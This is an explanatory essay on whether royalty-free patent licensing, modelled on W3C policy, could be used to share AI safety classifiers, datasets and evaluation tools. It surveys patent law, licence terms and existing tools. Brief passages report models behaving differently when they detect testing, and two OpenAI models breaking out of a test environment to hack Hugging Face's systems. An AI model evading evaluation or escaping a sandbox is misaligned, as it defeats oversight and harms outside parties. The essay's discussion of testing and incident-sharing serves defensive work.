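# Royalty-free patent licensing as a model for sharing AI safety techniques, datasets and evaluation tools

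## What can be licensed, and on what terms

A royalty-free patent licence lets others use a patented invention without paying the owner. Such licences are common in standards bodies, where companies agree on shared technical rules for things like web pages and Wi-Fi. Members often hold patents on technology that a standard requires. Some bodies ask members to license those patents free of charge, while others let them charge on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms.

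AI developers face a similar problem in deciding on what terms rivals should get a safety technique. When one company invents a better way to stop its model from helping someone build a weapon, the public gains if every developer uses it. But the inventor paid for the research and competes with the firms that want to copy it. The Shared AI License Foundation is trying to apply the royalty-free approach to AI developers' patents. Whether that approach suits safety work depends first on what the inventor owns, because a licence can only give permission that somebody has the right to refuse.

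The answer differs between techniques, datasets and evaluation tools, which together go by the name *safety tools* here. Imagine a developer that has built one of each:

- a **screening classifier**, a small model that reads every prompt and every answer and blocks the dangerous ones (a technique);
- a **prompt collection**, several thousand harmful requests for testing whether a model refuses (a dataset);
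- **test software**, which puts those requests to a model and grades the replies (an evaluation tool).

### What a patent gives its owner

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, the owner can stop others from commercially making, using, selling or importing the invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date. The right applies only in the country or region whose office granted it. Owners have to find infringers themselves and, usually, take them to court.

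In exchange for a patent, the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the description. The invention must also be new, not obvious to such a person, and capable of industrial use.

The novelty requirement matters for AI researchers because they tend to publish quickly. In many countries, anything made public before the filing date counts against the application, even the inventor's own paper, though WIPO notes that some countries allow a grace period of six to twelve months. A developer that posts a full account of its classifier before filing may therefore prevent anyone, itself included, from patenting it. For a researcher who only wants the method widely used, publishing is a cheap alternative to patenting it and offering a free licence. It is an incomplete alternative, because older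 patents may still cover parts of the method and someone may later patent an improvement.

Unlike a patent, copyright arises automatically when someone writes the code or the text, but it covers only the expression. A rival can read about the classifier and write its own version without infringing copyright, which does not cover ideas, procedures or mathematical concepts. Trade secrecy protects information only while the holder keeps it confidential, whereas a patent requires disclosure. Companies often combine these two weaker rights. WIPO describes firms that rely on copyright for the compiled program they ship and keep the source code secret. A contract can add almost any condition the parties agree to, but it binds only them.

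| Safety tool | Patent | Copyright | Secrecy and contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening classifier | Possible for a new training or screening method | Covers the code, not the method | Cover the trained model and the know-how |
| Prompt collection | Little or none | Can cover the wording and an original selection | Main protection for unpublished prompts |
| Test software | Only for a real technical advance in testing | Main protection for the code | Cover held-out test items |

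*Held-out test items* are evaluation questions that the tester keeps secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Their value depends entirely on that secrecy. A patent licence does not cover them, and patents matter mainly for the classifier.

### Can anyone patent a safeguard?

The law is unsettled on whether classifiers can be patented. Many countries refuse patents on mathematical methods, and on one view a classifier is largely mathematics. US courts apply a two-step test from the 2014 Supreme Court case *Alice v. CLS Bank*. A court first asks whether the patent claims an abstract idea. If it does, the court looks for an "inventive concept" that makes the claim significantly more than the idea itself.

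In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, applied that test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox*. Recentive held patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television stations show which game. It conceded that it had not invented the learning technique. The court held that claims which only apply established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data are not eligible for a patent. Repeated training on data did not make the claims eligible, because all machine learning involves it, and neither did doing a human task faster. Recentive's lawyers, Guy, Stavinoha, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), argued in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the ruling would push inventors towards secrecy. The petition presents only one side, but the incentive it describes is plausible. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the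 case on 8 December 2025, so the ruling stands (docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al*, 2025).

The US patent office has moved the other way. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (September 2025), its appeals panel accepted as patent-eligible a method of training a model on new tasks without making it forget earlier ones. *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025), a memo from the deputy commissioner for patents, added the decision to the examiners' manual. The manual's examples of eligible software inventions also include virus scanning and the detection of suspicious network traffic, which are among the older cases closest to a screening classifier. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) described the office as treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years.

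If the developer trained an ordinary text classifier on harmful prompts, it did roughly what Recentive did, and a patent on the result would be vulnerable to challenge. If it found a new way to train the classifier to detect new attacks without getting worse at detecting old ones, its case closely resembles *Desjardins*. But the memo instructs only examiners, and judges can still invalidate patents that examiners grant.

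The first stage of getting a patent has become easier to pass under British law. In *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held that a neural network is a computer program, which the law excludes from patents "as such". But it also held that a claim escapes the exclusion if it involves any physical hardware, however mundane, and a neural network always needs hardware. The court called this a very low hurdle. The applicant still has to show novelty and an inventive step, and features that contribute nothing technical don't count towards either.

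### The terms of a licence

Once somebody holds a valid patent, the argument moves to terms. The examples below all use the imaginary developer's tools.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Royalty-free licence | Permission to use a patent without paying for use; it may still carry conditions or a membership fee | Rivals run the classifier and owe nothing per prompt |
| Per-unit royalty | A payment that grows with use | Rivals pay a tenth of a cent for each prompt they screen |
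| Standard-essential patent | A patent that anyone who follows a given technical standard must infringe, absent a licence | A safety standard prescribes the classifier's exact method |
| FRAND (also RAND) | A patent holder's promise to a standards body to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | The owner may charge for that method, but asks similar developers for similar fees |
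| Cross-licence | An agreement in which companies license patents to one another | The owner swaps its classifier patent for a rival's patent on training |
| Patent pool | An arrangement that bundles several owners' patents into one licence | A start-up signs once and gets screening patents from six companies |
| Non-assertion pledge | A public promise not to enforce certain patents, usually with conditions | The owner announces that it will not sue over safety uses of the classifier |
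| Reciprocity | A condition that whoever takes a free licence must offer one in return | A rival that takes the classifier must open its own screening patents |
| Defensive termination | A clause that ends a licence when the licensee sues over patents | A rival sues the owner over a chip patent and loses the classifier |
| Field-of-use restriction | A term that permits use only for stated purposes | Licensees may screen for weapons requests but not for advertising |
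| Reach-through royalty | A claim by the owner of a research tool to a share of what others discover with it | The test software's owner wants a cut of revenue from any safeguard that others develop with it |
| Hold-up | Demanding more for a patent once users are locked in than they would have paid beforehand | The owner waits until rivals have built products around the classifier, then raises the price |

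Per-unit royalties give companies a reason to use a safeguard less. At a tenth of a cent per prompt, a service screening a billion prompts a day would owe $1 million a day, and it could halve the bill by screening half as many. A flat fee or a free licence does not create that incentive. FRAND (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory) terms leave the price open, and courts have had to work out what "reasonable" means in disputes over Wi-Fi and video patents.

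A royalty-free patent licence can still have conditions. Like any patent licence, it can limit the purpose, territory and period of use, and it often asks for something other than money in return. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020), a working paper from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several examples. Google let other companies use the patents in its "Open Patent Pledge" if they committed not to bring patent suits against Google. Microsoft offered free access to a large share of its patents, but only to paying customers of its Azure cloud service. Facebook tried to attach a defensive-termination clause to React, its open-source software for building web interfaces. Users who sued Facebook over patents would have lost their licences retroactively. Facebook dropped the plan after developers objected.

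Conditions like these burden some licensees much more than others. A start-up with no patents gives up almost nothing by promising not to sue, but a company with thousands of patents gives up significant leverage and may decide it would rather pay a modest fee.

### Why companies patent what they never mean to charge for

Much corporate patenting has little to do with royalties. Calvin and Leung found that the largest AI companies were building up patents while publishing their research and giving away code. They explain the patents largely as defence, since a company with a big portfolio can countersue, which deters rivals from suing. Suzanne Michel, then senior patent counsel at Google, called this "mutually assured destruction" in 2013 and said that a company cannot opt out of it. Deterrence had already failed in the smartphone disputes, and in 2011 Apple and Google each spent more on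 patent lawsuits and big patent purchases combined than on research and development. Patents also help a company gain access to another's inventions, because it can offer a cross-licence in return.

Counter-suits do not deter a firm that only owns patents, because it makes no products that could infringe anything. *Exploring Patent Pools as a Regulatory Tool for Managing AI-Related Patents* (Kasap, 2026), a study for a Japanese research institute, reports that such firms have bought portfolios of AI patents in the United States and enforced them in court, in a few cases against small companies. A developer's best protection against them is to patent a method before anyone else does, or to publish it so that nobody can. Patenting is the more expensive option. On the 2020 fee schedule that Calvin and Leung reproduce, a large company paid $12,600 in maintenance fees to keep one US patent in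 force for its full term.

These motives help explain the steep rise in AI patents, although many companies do patent to earn money. Patent offices worldwide granted 3,833 AI patents in 2010 and 122,511 in 2023, a 32-fold increase, according to figures Kasap takes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts the 2024 total at 131,121, with 74.2% in China and 12.1% in the United States. Most of these patents, which cover everything from computer vision to medical diagnosis, have nothing to do with safety tools, and a patent granted only in China does not stop anyone from using the method in California.

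The totals also don't show that patents are blocking AI work. The usual worry is a *patent thicket*, in which a newcomer needs licences from many owners before it can sell anything. Kasap sees early signs of thickets in products such as automated vehicles and medical devices, but no severe risk to AI innovation in the current market. Kasap based that judgement partly on eleven interviews, and the interviewees did not all agree. Kasap also cites evidence that AI patents fail more often than other patents when challenged in the US, so some of the 131,121 are worth less than they look.

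Some of the developers with the most capable models have very few patents they could license to one another to share safeguards. *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), by the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS, counts 671 US applications for AI patents by Google in 2025, 585 by Microsoft, 27 by OpenAI and 7 by Anthropic. The company found no AI patents belonging to xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Recent counts can be low because many patent offices publish applications only 18 months after filing, but that delay affects Google's figure too. IFI CLAIMS notes that some companies rely more on trade secrets.

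## How AI safety tools and datasets are shared today

Developers and public bodies give away a good deal of AI safety software. Most use open-source licences, standard terms that let anyone copy, change and redistribute a program without paying or asking first. These licences mainly cover copyright. Some also grant permission under the publisher's patents, while others contain no patent terms, so how much a separate royalty-free patent licence would add varies from tool to tool. The five tools below include evaluation software, screening classifiers and a benchmark built on a large collection of test prompts.

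### Inspect and Petri

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect in May 2024. Testers use this framework to build their own evaluations. Its documentation, *Inspect*, describes ready-made components for prompting a model, giving it tools, holding a conversation over several turns and having a model grade the answers. Outside programmers can add new scoring methods as separate packages. The Institute chose the MIT licence, one of the shortest and most permissive open-source licences. It still maintains the software, and the package page, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), gives a release date of 26 September 2026.

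Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test models for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to help with harmful requests. One model, the auditor, plays out a simulated situation with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript for bad behaviour. Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports that the UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. The software-download site SourceForge lists *Inspect Petri* under the MIT licence.

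Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Anthropic wanted governments and other developers to see the results as neutral, which is hard when the company that writes the test also sells some of the models being tested. Petri was already free, so price played no part in the decision, and no licence could have solved the neutrality problem. The handover also made Meridian Labs responsible for upkeep, which costs money.

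### Two classifiers with very different licences

OpenAI and Meta have each published a classifier that does roughly what the imaginary developer's does.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces models that reason about whether content breaks a written policy that the user supplies. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it without training anything. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It isn't given the written rules behind those labels, so changing the rules means training it again.

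OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. OpenAI's usage policy for its gpt-oss models also applies, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*.

The free models are an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses on its own products, and they do not seem clearly inferior to it. They did slightly better than Safety Reasoner on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, though the difference was not statistically significant. They did slightly worse on ToxicChat, a public test based on real users' questions to a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform the free models, but a company that wants that level of performance has to find the examples itself.

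Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a more conventional classifier, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It takes text and images, labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe, and gives the category of harm if it is unsafe. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model's documentation and licence, reports that the classifier caught 69% of unsafe English answers in an in-house test and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. It caught 43% of unsafe answers across seven other languages.

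Meta's licence is royalty-free and covers the company's "intellectual property or other rights" in the model, which is broad enough to include patents. But it has conditions that would matter a great deal to a competitor:

- If a company's products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the company has no rights under the licence unless Meta agrees to grant them, and Meta is free to refuse.
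- Anyone who uses Llama Guard or its output to train another AI model, and then distributes that model, must start its name with "Llama".
- Anyone who goes to court claiming that the model or its output infringes their intellectual property loses the licence, even if they only raised the claim after someone else sued them.

The first condition excludes the companies that could protect the most people with the classifier, so a royalty-free licence can still shut out the owner's largest competitors.

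### A benchmark with secret questions

MLCommons, an industry body that produces benchmarks, runs a safety test called AILuminate. The test gives a chatbot thousands of prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard and grades the replies. MLCommons now offers it in English, French and Chinese, along with a related test for *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide for developers, describes four versions of the test with increasingly strict terms. The demo version has 1,200 prompts under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) that lets anyone reuse them with credit. The offline practice version has 12,000 prompts under MLCommons' own licence, and MLCommons asks developers to contact it for the full set. In the online practice version, MLCommons' private grading model scores the replies. The official test uses the same grader and another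 12,000 prompts, which are confidential. The software for running tests is under the Apache 2.0 licence.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also forbid developers from publishing results from the demo or any other unofficial version. MLCommons might not be able to enforce this against someone who downloaded the demo prompts under the Creative Commons licence and didn't mention AILuminate in the write-up, but a company that wants an official grade has good reason to comply anyway.

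AILuminate and Llama Guard depend on each other. Developers who run the free versions of AILuminate can use Llama Guard as the grader, and Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to recognise MLCommons' hazard categories, plus one Meta added for the abuse of code-running tools. The two tools are compatible because they share a list of hazards, and sharing it required no patent licence.

| Tool | Licence | Permission under patents | Not included |
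| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect | MIT | Not mentioned | Part of the research software behind the Institute's own evaluations |
| Petri | MIT | Not mentioned | The models it tests and the computing power to run them |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy | Express | Safety Reasoner and OpenAI's internal policies |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Community License | Within a general grant of intellectual property | Meta's in-house test set |
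| AILuminate | Apache 2.0 for the software; separate terms for each set of prompts | Express for the software; none for the Creative Commons prompts | The official prompts and the private grader |

### What MIT and Apache 2.0 do about patents

The MIT licence gives permission to use, copy, modify and sell the software, but doesn't mention patents. Suppose the imaginary developer releases its classifier under MIT while holding a patent on the screening method. A user could argue that the licence must imply permission under the patent too, because permission to use the software would be worthless if the developer could sue over the patent. This is a good argument, but the user would be relying on a court to decide how far the implied permission goes, for example whether it covers a heavily modified version.

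The risk looks small for Inspect and Petri. A government institute has little reason to sue people for using its testing software, and Anthropic applied for very few AI patents in 2025. The omission would matter more if the publisher owned thousands of patents.

Under Apache 2.0, each contributor to the software grants its users a royalty-free licence to any of the contributor's patents that the contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or in combination with the software it was contributed to. Under the defensive-termination clause, a user who sues anyone, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses the patent licences that came with the software. The user keeps the copyright permission and can go on running the program unless a contributor has a patent on it.

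This grant covers the published software but not the underlying technique. A rival may download and run the developer's Apache-licensed classifier, but the grant doesn't permit it to train its own classifier by the patented method described in the developer's research.

Large developers will often want to train their own safety classifiers, because classifiers reflect their makers' policies. Meta says it did not compare Llama Guard 4 with competitors' classifiers because they typically follow different policies. If somebody holds a valid patent on the method behind a classifier, a royalty-free patent licence would let rivals use that method in classifiers they train themselves, which Apache 2.0 does not.

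Neither licence protects users from a company that contributed nothing to the classifier but may own a patent on part of it, because that company hasn't agreed to license its patent. Open-source publishers generally offer their software without a warranty. Meta expressly refuses to guarantee that Llama Guard doesn't infringe other people's rights, and it requires users to cover its losses if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. A small company that adopts a free safeguard could therefore have to pay for a patent dispute over technology it didn't develop.

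### OpenMDW and the argument over suing

Open-source licences were written for code, but a classifier also includes trained weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and may come with training data, test prompts and documentation. LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, describes a framework that recommends an open-source licence for code, a data licence for weights and datasets, and a Creative Commons licence for documents. *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* points out that handling these different licences is difficult for machine-learning specialists who aren't also lawyers.

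The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, wrote OpenMDW to cover everything in a release with a single licence. *AI Drives Need For New Open Source Licenses* (Gatto, 2025) describes it as a royalty-free licence under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights. Database rights, which exist in some countries, protect the investment in collecting data. Users must keep the licence text and original notices with any copy they share, and they owe nothing for the model's output.

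Under OpenMDW, the imaginary developer could publish the classifier, the prompt collection and the test software together, and nobody would have to work out which licence covered which file. OpenMDW does not oblige it to publish all three. The permission under trade secrets applies only to what the developer hands over, so anything it keeps back stays secret.

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation was seeking approval for version 1.1 from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which reviews and approves open-source licences. The only substantive change was to the termination clause. Under version 1.0, a user who started a patent suit over the model or the materials released with it lost all rights to them. Version 1.1 extends this to users who start a copyright suit.

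Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, defended the change on behalf of the Linux Foundation. Defensive termination is meant to stop people from using a work while claiming in court that it is unlawful. When Apache 2.0 appeared in 2004, such a lawsuit would most likely have been over a patent. Companies that publish models today are more likely to face copyright suits over their training data, so a clause limited to patents would miss the main threat. Some companies had already gone further in their own licences. NVIDIA's licence inspired the new clause, and Meta's also applies to claims about a model's output, which OpenMDW does not cover.

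Pamela Chestek objected that a developer who just wants to run a model would have to give up any infringement claim, even a fair one. Dolan replied that the developer could still sue and collect anything a court awarded, and would only lose the right to keep using the model. Developers who wanted to be able to sue without losing their model could pick one under Apache 2.0 or MIT. Dolan also said that small publishers could not afford to fight such suits, and that at least one had already decided against releasing a model because of the risk. Chestek thought they disagreed about whose interests were more important to protect, and left the decision to the OSI.

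| Licence | Lawsuit that triggers termination | What the user loses | Does a countersuit trigger it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT | None | Nothing | No |
| Apache 2.0 | Patent claim against the software | Patent permission only | Yes |
| OpenMDW 1.0 | Patent claim against the model materials | All permission | No |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | Patent or copyright claim against the model materials | All permission | No |
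| Llama 4 | Any intellectual-property claim against the model or its output | All permission | Yes |

When a licence covers a safeguard, its termination clause can leave people unprotected because of a dispute they have no part in. For example, a newspaper might screen its chatbot with a classifier released under OpenMDW 1.1. If the newspaper sues the classifier's publisher, claiming that the weights infringe the copyright in its articles, it has to stop using the classifier, and its readers lose that protection. The newspaper could avoid this by installing a different classifier first. The problem doesn't arise under Apache 2.0, because a copyright suit has no effect on the licence.

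### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA and nearly 40 organisations launched a larger sharing effort, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Its members build and share security tools for AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Just over a week later, NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* put the membership at more than 120. On 2 September the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which offered a neutral host for competing companies, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

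*NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the alliance's first members and that the reason was unclear. All three have released open tools, so their absence doesn't show that they object to sharing. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers needed to take part and that the industry needed agreed rules on who is liable when an agent acts without authorisation.

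Members have contributed a variety of tools. NVIDIA's Garak tests whether a model leaks data or can be jailbroken, and Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks on a model to help testers find its weaknesses. The French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, a safety classifier for text and images.

*AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, invites members to contribute open tools, models or research but does not prescribe a licence. Membership alone therefore does not establish which patents a company may use, and users have to check the terms of each contribution. Mistral released Shieldstral under Apache 2.0, which includes an express patent grant. NVIDIA's list of contributions includes its Nemotron models, and Dolan notes that the current Nemotron licence ends if a user claims in court that the model's output infringes.

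The Alliance's most ambitious proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which members would report incidents and near misses in confidence. Reviewers would look for recurring failures, warn the people affected and publish recommendations. To investigate an agent that broke into a real system, for example, reviewers might need its prompts, its record of actions, the version of each safeguard and the credentials it used. They could then recommend blocking the agent's network access by default, or stopping it automatically whenever its permitted scope is unclear. SAFE was still a draft open for comment in September.

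Making a safety tool free does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 pointed out to Muncaster that anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can modify or remove its safety controls. A better licence helps only developers that want a safeguard but lack permission to use it.

### What a patent licence leaves out

Even if every company licensed all its safety patents for free, developers would still lack several things that they need from one another.

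AILuminate's confidential prompts are held-out test items. For its first published AILuminate results, MLCommons did not give the tested models the prompts in advance or access to the grader, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). MLCommons uses an online service that sends prompts to the model one at a time and collects the replies, so a developer can get a grade without receiving the prompts beforehand. Whoever hosts the model could still record the prompts as they arrive. Guarding against this requires trust, a contract or regular changes to the prompts.

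Some evaluations need hazardous data. For example, testing whether a model gives real help with a weapon may require a set of correct answers, which would also help someone build the weapon. The owner of such a dataset will want to choose who receives it and forbid recipients to pass it on. Open licences allow redistribution, and a patent licence does not give anyone access to the data, so the owner has to rely on secure storage and individual contracts.

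The UK AI Security Institute found that publishing Inspect was not enough, and *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* announced a guide to the methods and practices the institute had developed while evaluating advanced models. OpenAI has voluntarily published similar practical knowledge about Safety Reasoner. The company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on sensitive subjects such as biology, and sends only that content to the slower reasoning model. When it launches a product, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns what the real risks are. A company that only licensed a patent on the classifier would have no duty to explain any of these practices beyond what the patent discloses.

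Safeguards can be expensive to run even when the software is free. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. This cost grows with use, as a per-unit royalty does, but a patent owner cannot waive it. A developer that struggles to pay for computing would gain more from a classifier that is cheaper to run than from a free licence to an expensive one.

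Petri is free, but a tester also needs access to a model. Models can often detect from artificial details that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Anthropic therefore made an add-on called Dish, which runs the tests with the real *system prompt* (standing instructions) and surrounding software that the model is used with. A model's developer has both, but an outside tester, such as a rival developer, may have neither and so get less realistic results from the same free software.

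Access can also fail when a company needs a rival's model to defend itself. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Muncaster reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model with downloadable weights to repel the attack, because safety filters made closed American models less useful. A licence to OpenAI's patents would not have given Hugging Face a capable model it could use for this work.

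Companies that sell access to their models can restrict what customers do with the output. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit its use for building competing models. Suppose a developer trains a screening classifier on 50,000 sample conversations written by a rival's model. Even if the rival had licensed all its classifier patents to the developer, it could still object that the developer had broken its terms of service. Whether a small classifier counts as a competing model would depend on the wording of the contract. Meta, by contrast, lets developers use output from its Llama models to train other models if they follow its rule for naming those models. To let rivals build safeguards freely, a developer would need to change its customer contract as well as license its patents.

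## Web standards: the W3C's royalty-free policy

An open-source licence covers what one publisher releases, but several companies may own patents on a single technical standard, and anyone who uses the standard needs permission from all of them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Tim Berners-Lee launched in 1994, writes the standards for web pages, including HTML. It asks the companies that help write each standard to license their patents on it free of charge. Some of those companies wanted to charge, and the W3C spent more than three years settling whether they could.

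### The fight over royalties

In its early years the W3C had no licensing policy, and contributors mostly left patents alone. That changed in 1998 and 1999, when patents held up five of its specifications, according to *Introducing the W3C Patent Policy* (Weitzner, 2005). One was P3P, a format in which websites could describe their privacy practices. Work on it stopped because a participant in the P3P working group held a patent and could sue people who built software for the format. *W3C's Response to Public Comments on the Patent Policy Framework Working Draft* (Daly, 2001) recounts that the W3C asked developers for evidence of earlier inventions, analysed the patent and concluded that P3P did not infringe it.

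The W3C started work on a patent policy in October 1999 and published a draft in August 2001. *W3C Patent Policy Framework* (Herman, Peterson and colleagues, 2001) proposed that each working group choose at the outset between royalty-free licences and FRAND terms (which the W3C called RAND). The drafters included employees of Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Philips and Apple. Some drafters expected the web to follow telecommunications and consumer electronics, which had flourished on standards that carried royalties. Others thought that even a reasonable fee would be a barrier in such a decentralised industry.

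More than 2,000 public comments arrived, most of them negative, eWeek reported. The browser developer Mozilla objected that standards with royalties went against the W3C's stated role. W3C's *Public Issues for Patent Policy Framework of 20010816* (2001) sorts the comments by theme:

- Royalties would hurt open-source developers. (Somebody who gives a program away has no sales revenue to pay a fee from, and may not know how many copies exist.)
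- The web would split between free and paid standards.
- Developers would avoid a standard merely because they feared infringing a patent.
- The definition of FRAND was too loose, and patent owners could raise their fees later.

The total overstates the considered opposition, since it included form letters and comments from people who thought they would have to pay to use the web. But the objection about open-source software was serious, and "reasonable" fees do not resolve it.

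IBM (2001), by contrast, preferred a policy with FRAND terms only. It argued that companies contribute more of their patented technology when they can charge for it, which makes the standard technically better. In *Do Web Standards and Patents Mix?* (Clark, 2002), Larry Horn of MPEG LA, which represents owners of video patents, argued that people wouldn't develop the technology without payment. He pointed out that the video standard MPEG-2 had spread widely despite its royalties. MPEG-2 shows that royalties need not prevent adoption, but a browser developer with nothing to sell would still have no sales revenue to pay them.

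In February 2002 the W3C removed the FRAND option. Weitzner, who chaired the group writing the policy, said that independent developers, the open-source community and many W3C members had asked for royalty-free standards, according to InternetNews' *W3C Removes RAND From Patent Policy*. Berners-Lee approved the policy in May 2003, and the W3C replaced it with a new version in February 2004 (W3C 2004). The main change, according to the W3C's FAQ (W3C 2003), was that participants now had a duty to license. Before that, the W3C had only set an expectation that its standards would be free to use.

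### Why patent owners agreed

Most of these companies stood to earn more from the web than from patents on it. Clark reported that companies had often given up licensing revenue from internet standards because they hoped for larger profits from products that used them.

Microsoft and IBM had contributed technology to WSDL, a format for describing online services so that other programs can use them. They generally charged for this technology, but agreed to license it for free after Hewlett-Packard protested. Bob Suter, IBM's director of e-business standards strategy, told Clark that royalties could discourage companies from using the standards and delay products in a lucrative market, which might cost more than the royalties brought in. Companies also hesitated to set high fees because competitors could later do the same to them. Suter's argument is more persuasive than it would be from an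 open-source campaigner, because IBM had asked for FRAND terms only a year earlier.

Berners-Lee also defended the policy "from a revenue perspective" in the decision reproduced in Cover Pages (2003), arguing that a bigger web would create more opportunities to make money from applications, including by licensing patents on them. He accepted that the policy discouraged companies from charging everyone who followed a standard, and that some members had opposed it. Participants also gave up fairly little by agreeing, since they had to license only the patents that a particular standard required and could go on charging for the rest.

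It is unclear how much the policy contributed to the web's success, because the web had already grown enormously on free standards before the policy existed, and nobody can observe how it would have done with royalties. Companies that disliked the terms could take their work to another organisation. eWeek's editorial *Web Patents* (2002) complained that IBM and Microsoft had shifted some of their web-services work. Both had helped to form a separate organisation for web-services guidelines, whose members kept their own licensing terms. The W3C's policy therefore worked partly because companies that wanted royalties on a given technology could stay away.

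### What a participant promises

The current policy, dated 15 May 2025, requires anyone who joins a W3C working group to license all their "essential" patent claims on the group's standard. This commitment lasts for the life of the patents, even if the participant later leaves the W3C. W3C members outside the group have no duty to license, but when the W3C asks, they must disclose any patent they know of and believe the standard requires.

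A claim is one of the numbered statements at the end of a patent that define what the owner can stop others from doing. It is essential only if nobody can follow the required parts of the standard without infringing it. If engineers have another way to comply, the owner's promise to license does not cover the claim. The W3C judges this by the technology available when it published the first formal review draft containing the relevant text, so an alternative invented later does not release the owner from that promise.

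The definition does not cover examples in the standard, or general technology such as chips and compilers that a product may need but the standard doesn't describe. It covers the required parts only to the extent that they set "architectural and interoperability requirements", which roughly means rules for how the pieces of a system fit together and exchange information.

A participant can also refuse to license a particular patent claim and stay in the working group. To do so, it must name the patent and the affected sections of the standard within 150 days of the first public draft. If a later review draft adds material that makes another of its claims essential, it has 60 days to exclude that claim. A participant that misses the deadline for a claim has agreed to license it. A participant can instead resign within 90 days of the first public draft and avoid having to license anything for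 that standard, though it must still disclose patents. If it leaves later, its licensing commitment still covers what the drafts contained while it was a participant.

These deadlines address one of IBM's complaints. Under the 2001 draft, companies could normally opt out until 60 days after the "last call" for comments, when most of the work was finished. IBM pointed out that other participants might already have relied on getting a licence by then. The W3C let companies keep the right to exclude patents but moved the main deadline close to the start of the work, when a group can still change its design easily.

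The policy also limits the conditions an owner can attach to the free licence:

| Condition | Does the W3C allow it? |
| --- | --- |
| Charging a fee | No |
| Limiting the licence to products that implement the standard | Yes |
| Requiring a free licence in return | Yes, for the licensee's own essential claims |
| Suspending the licence of someone who sues the owner | Only if the suit is over claims essential to a W3C standard |
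| Refusing a licence to large competitors | No |
| Other restrictions on the licensee's behaviour | No, apart from routine terms such as how to resolve disputes |

IBM wanted patent owners to be able to withdraw a licence from any company that sued them over any patent. The W3C's rule is narrower, so a company can sue a patent owner over an unrelated chip patent and keep its licence to the web standard.

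A W3C licence must be available to everyone, so Meta could not include the 700-million-user threshold it applies to Llama Guard. But the policy's ban on other restrictions would also prevent a patent owner concerned about safety from licensing only to companies that test their models or report incidents.

### When a participant refuses

If a company excludes a claim that may be essential, the W3C sets up a patent advisory group. The group consists mainly of representatives of the W3C members in the working group, along with W3C staff and a lawyer. It may conclude that the concern has been resolved, or ask the working group to design around the patent. It may also recommend abandoning the work or withdrawing a standard the W3C has already issued.

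As a last resort, the advisory group can propose accepting the patent on other terms, which could include a royalty. Its members must reach consensus, explain why the standard needs the technology and publish the proposed licence terms. The public and the W3C's members can then comment before the W3C decides. Weitzner said in 2003 that an exception would need nearly unanimous support.

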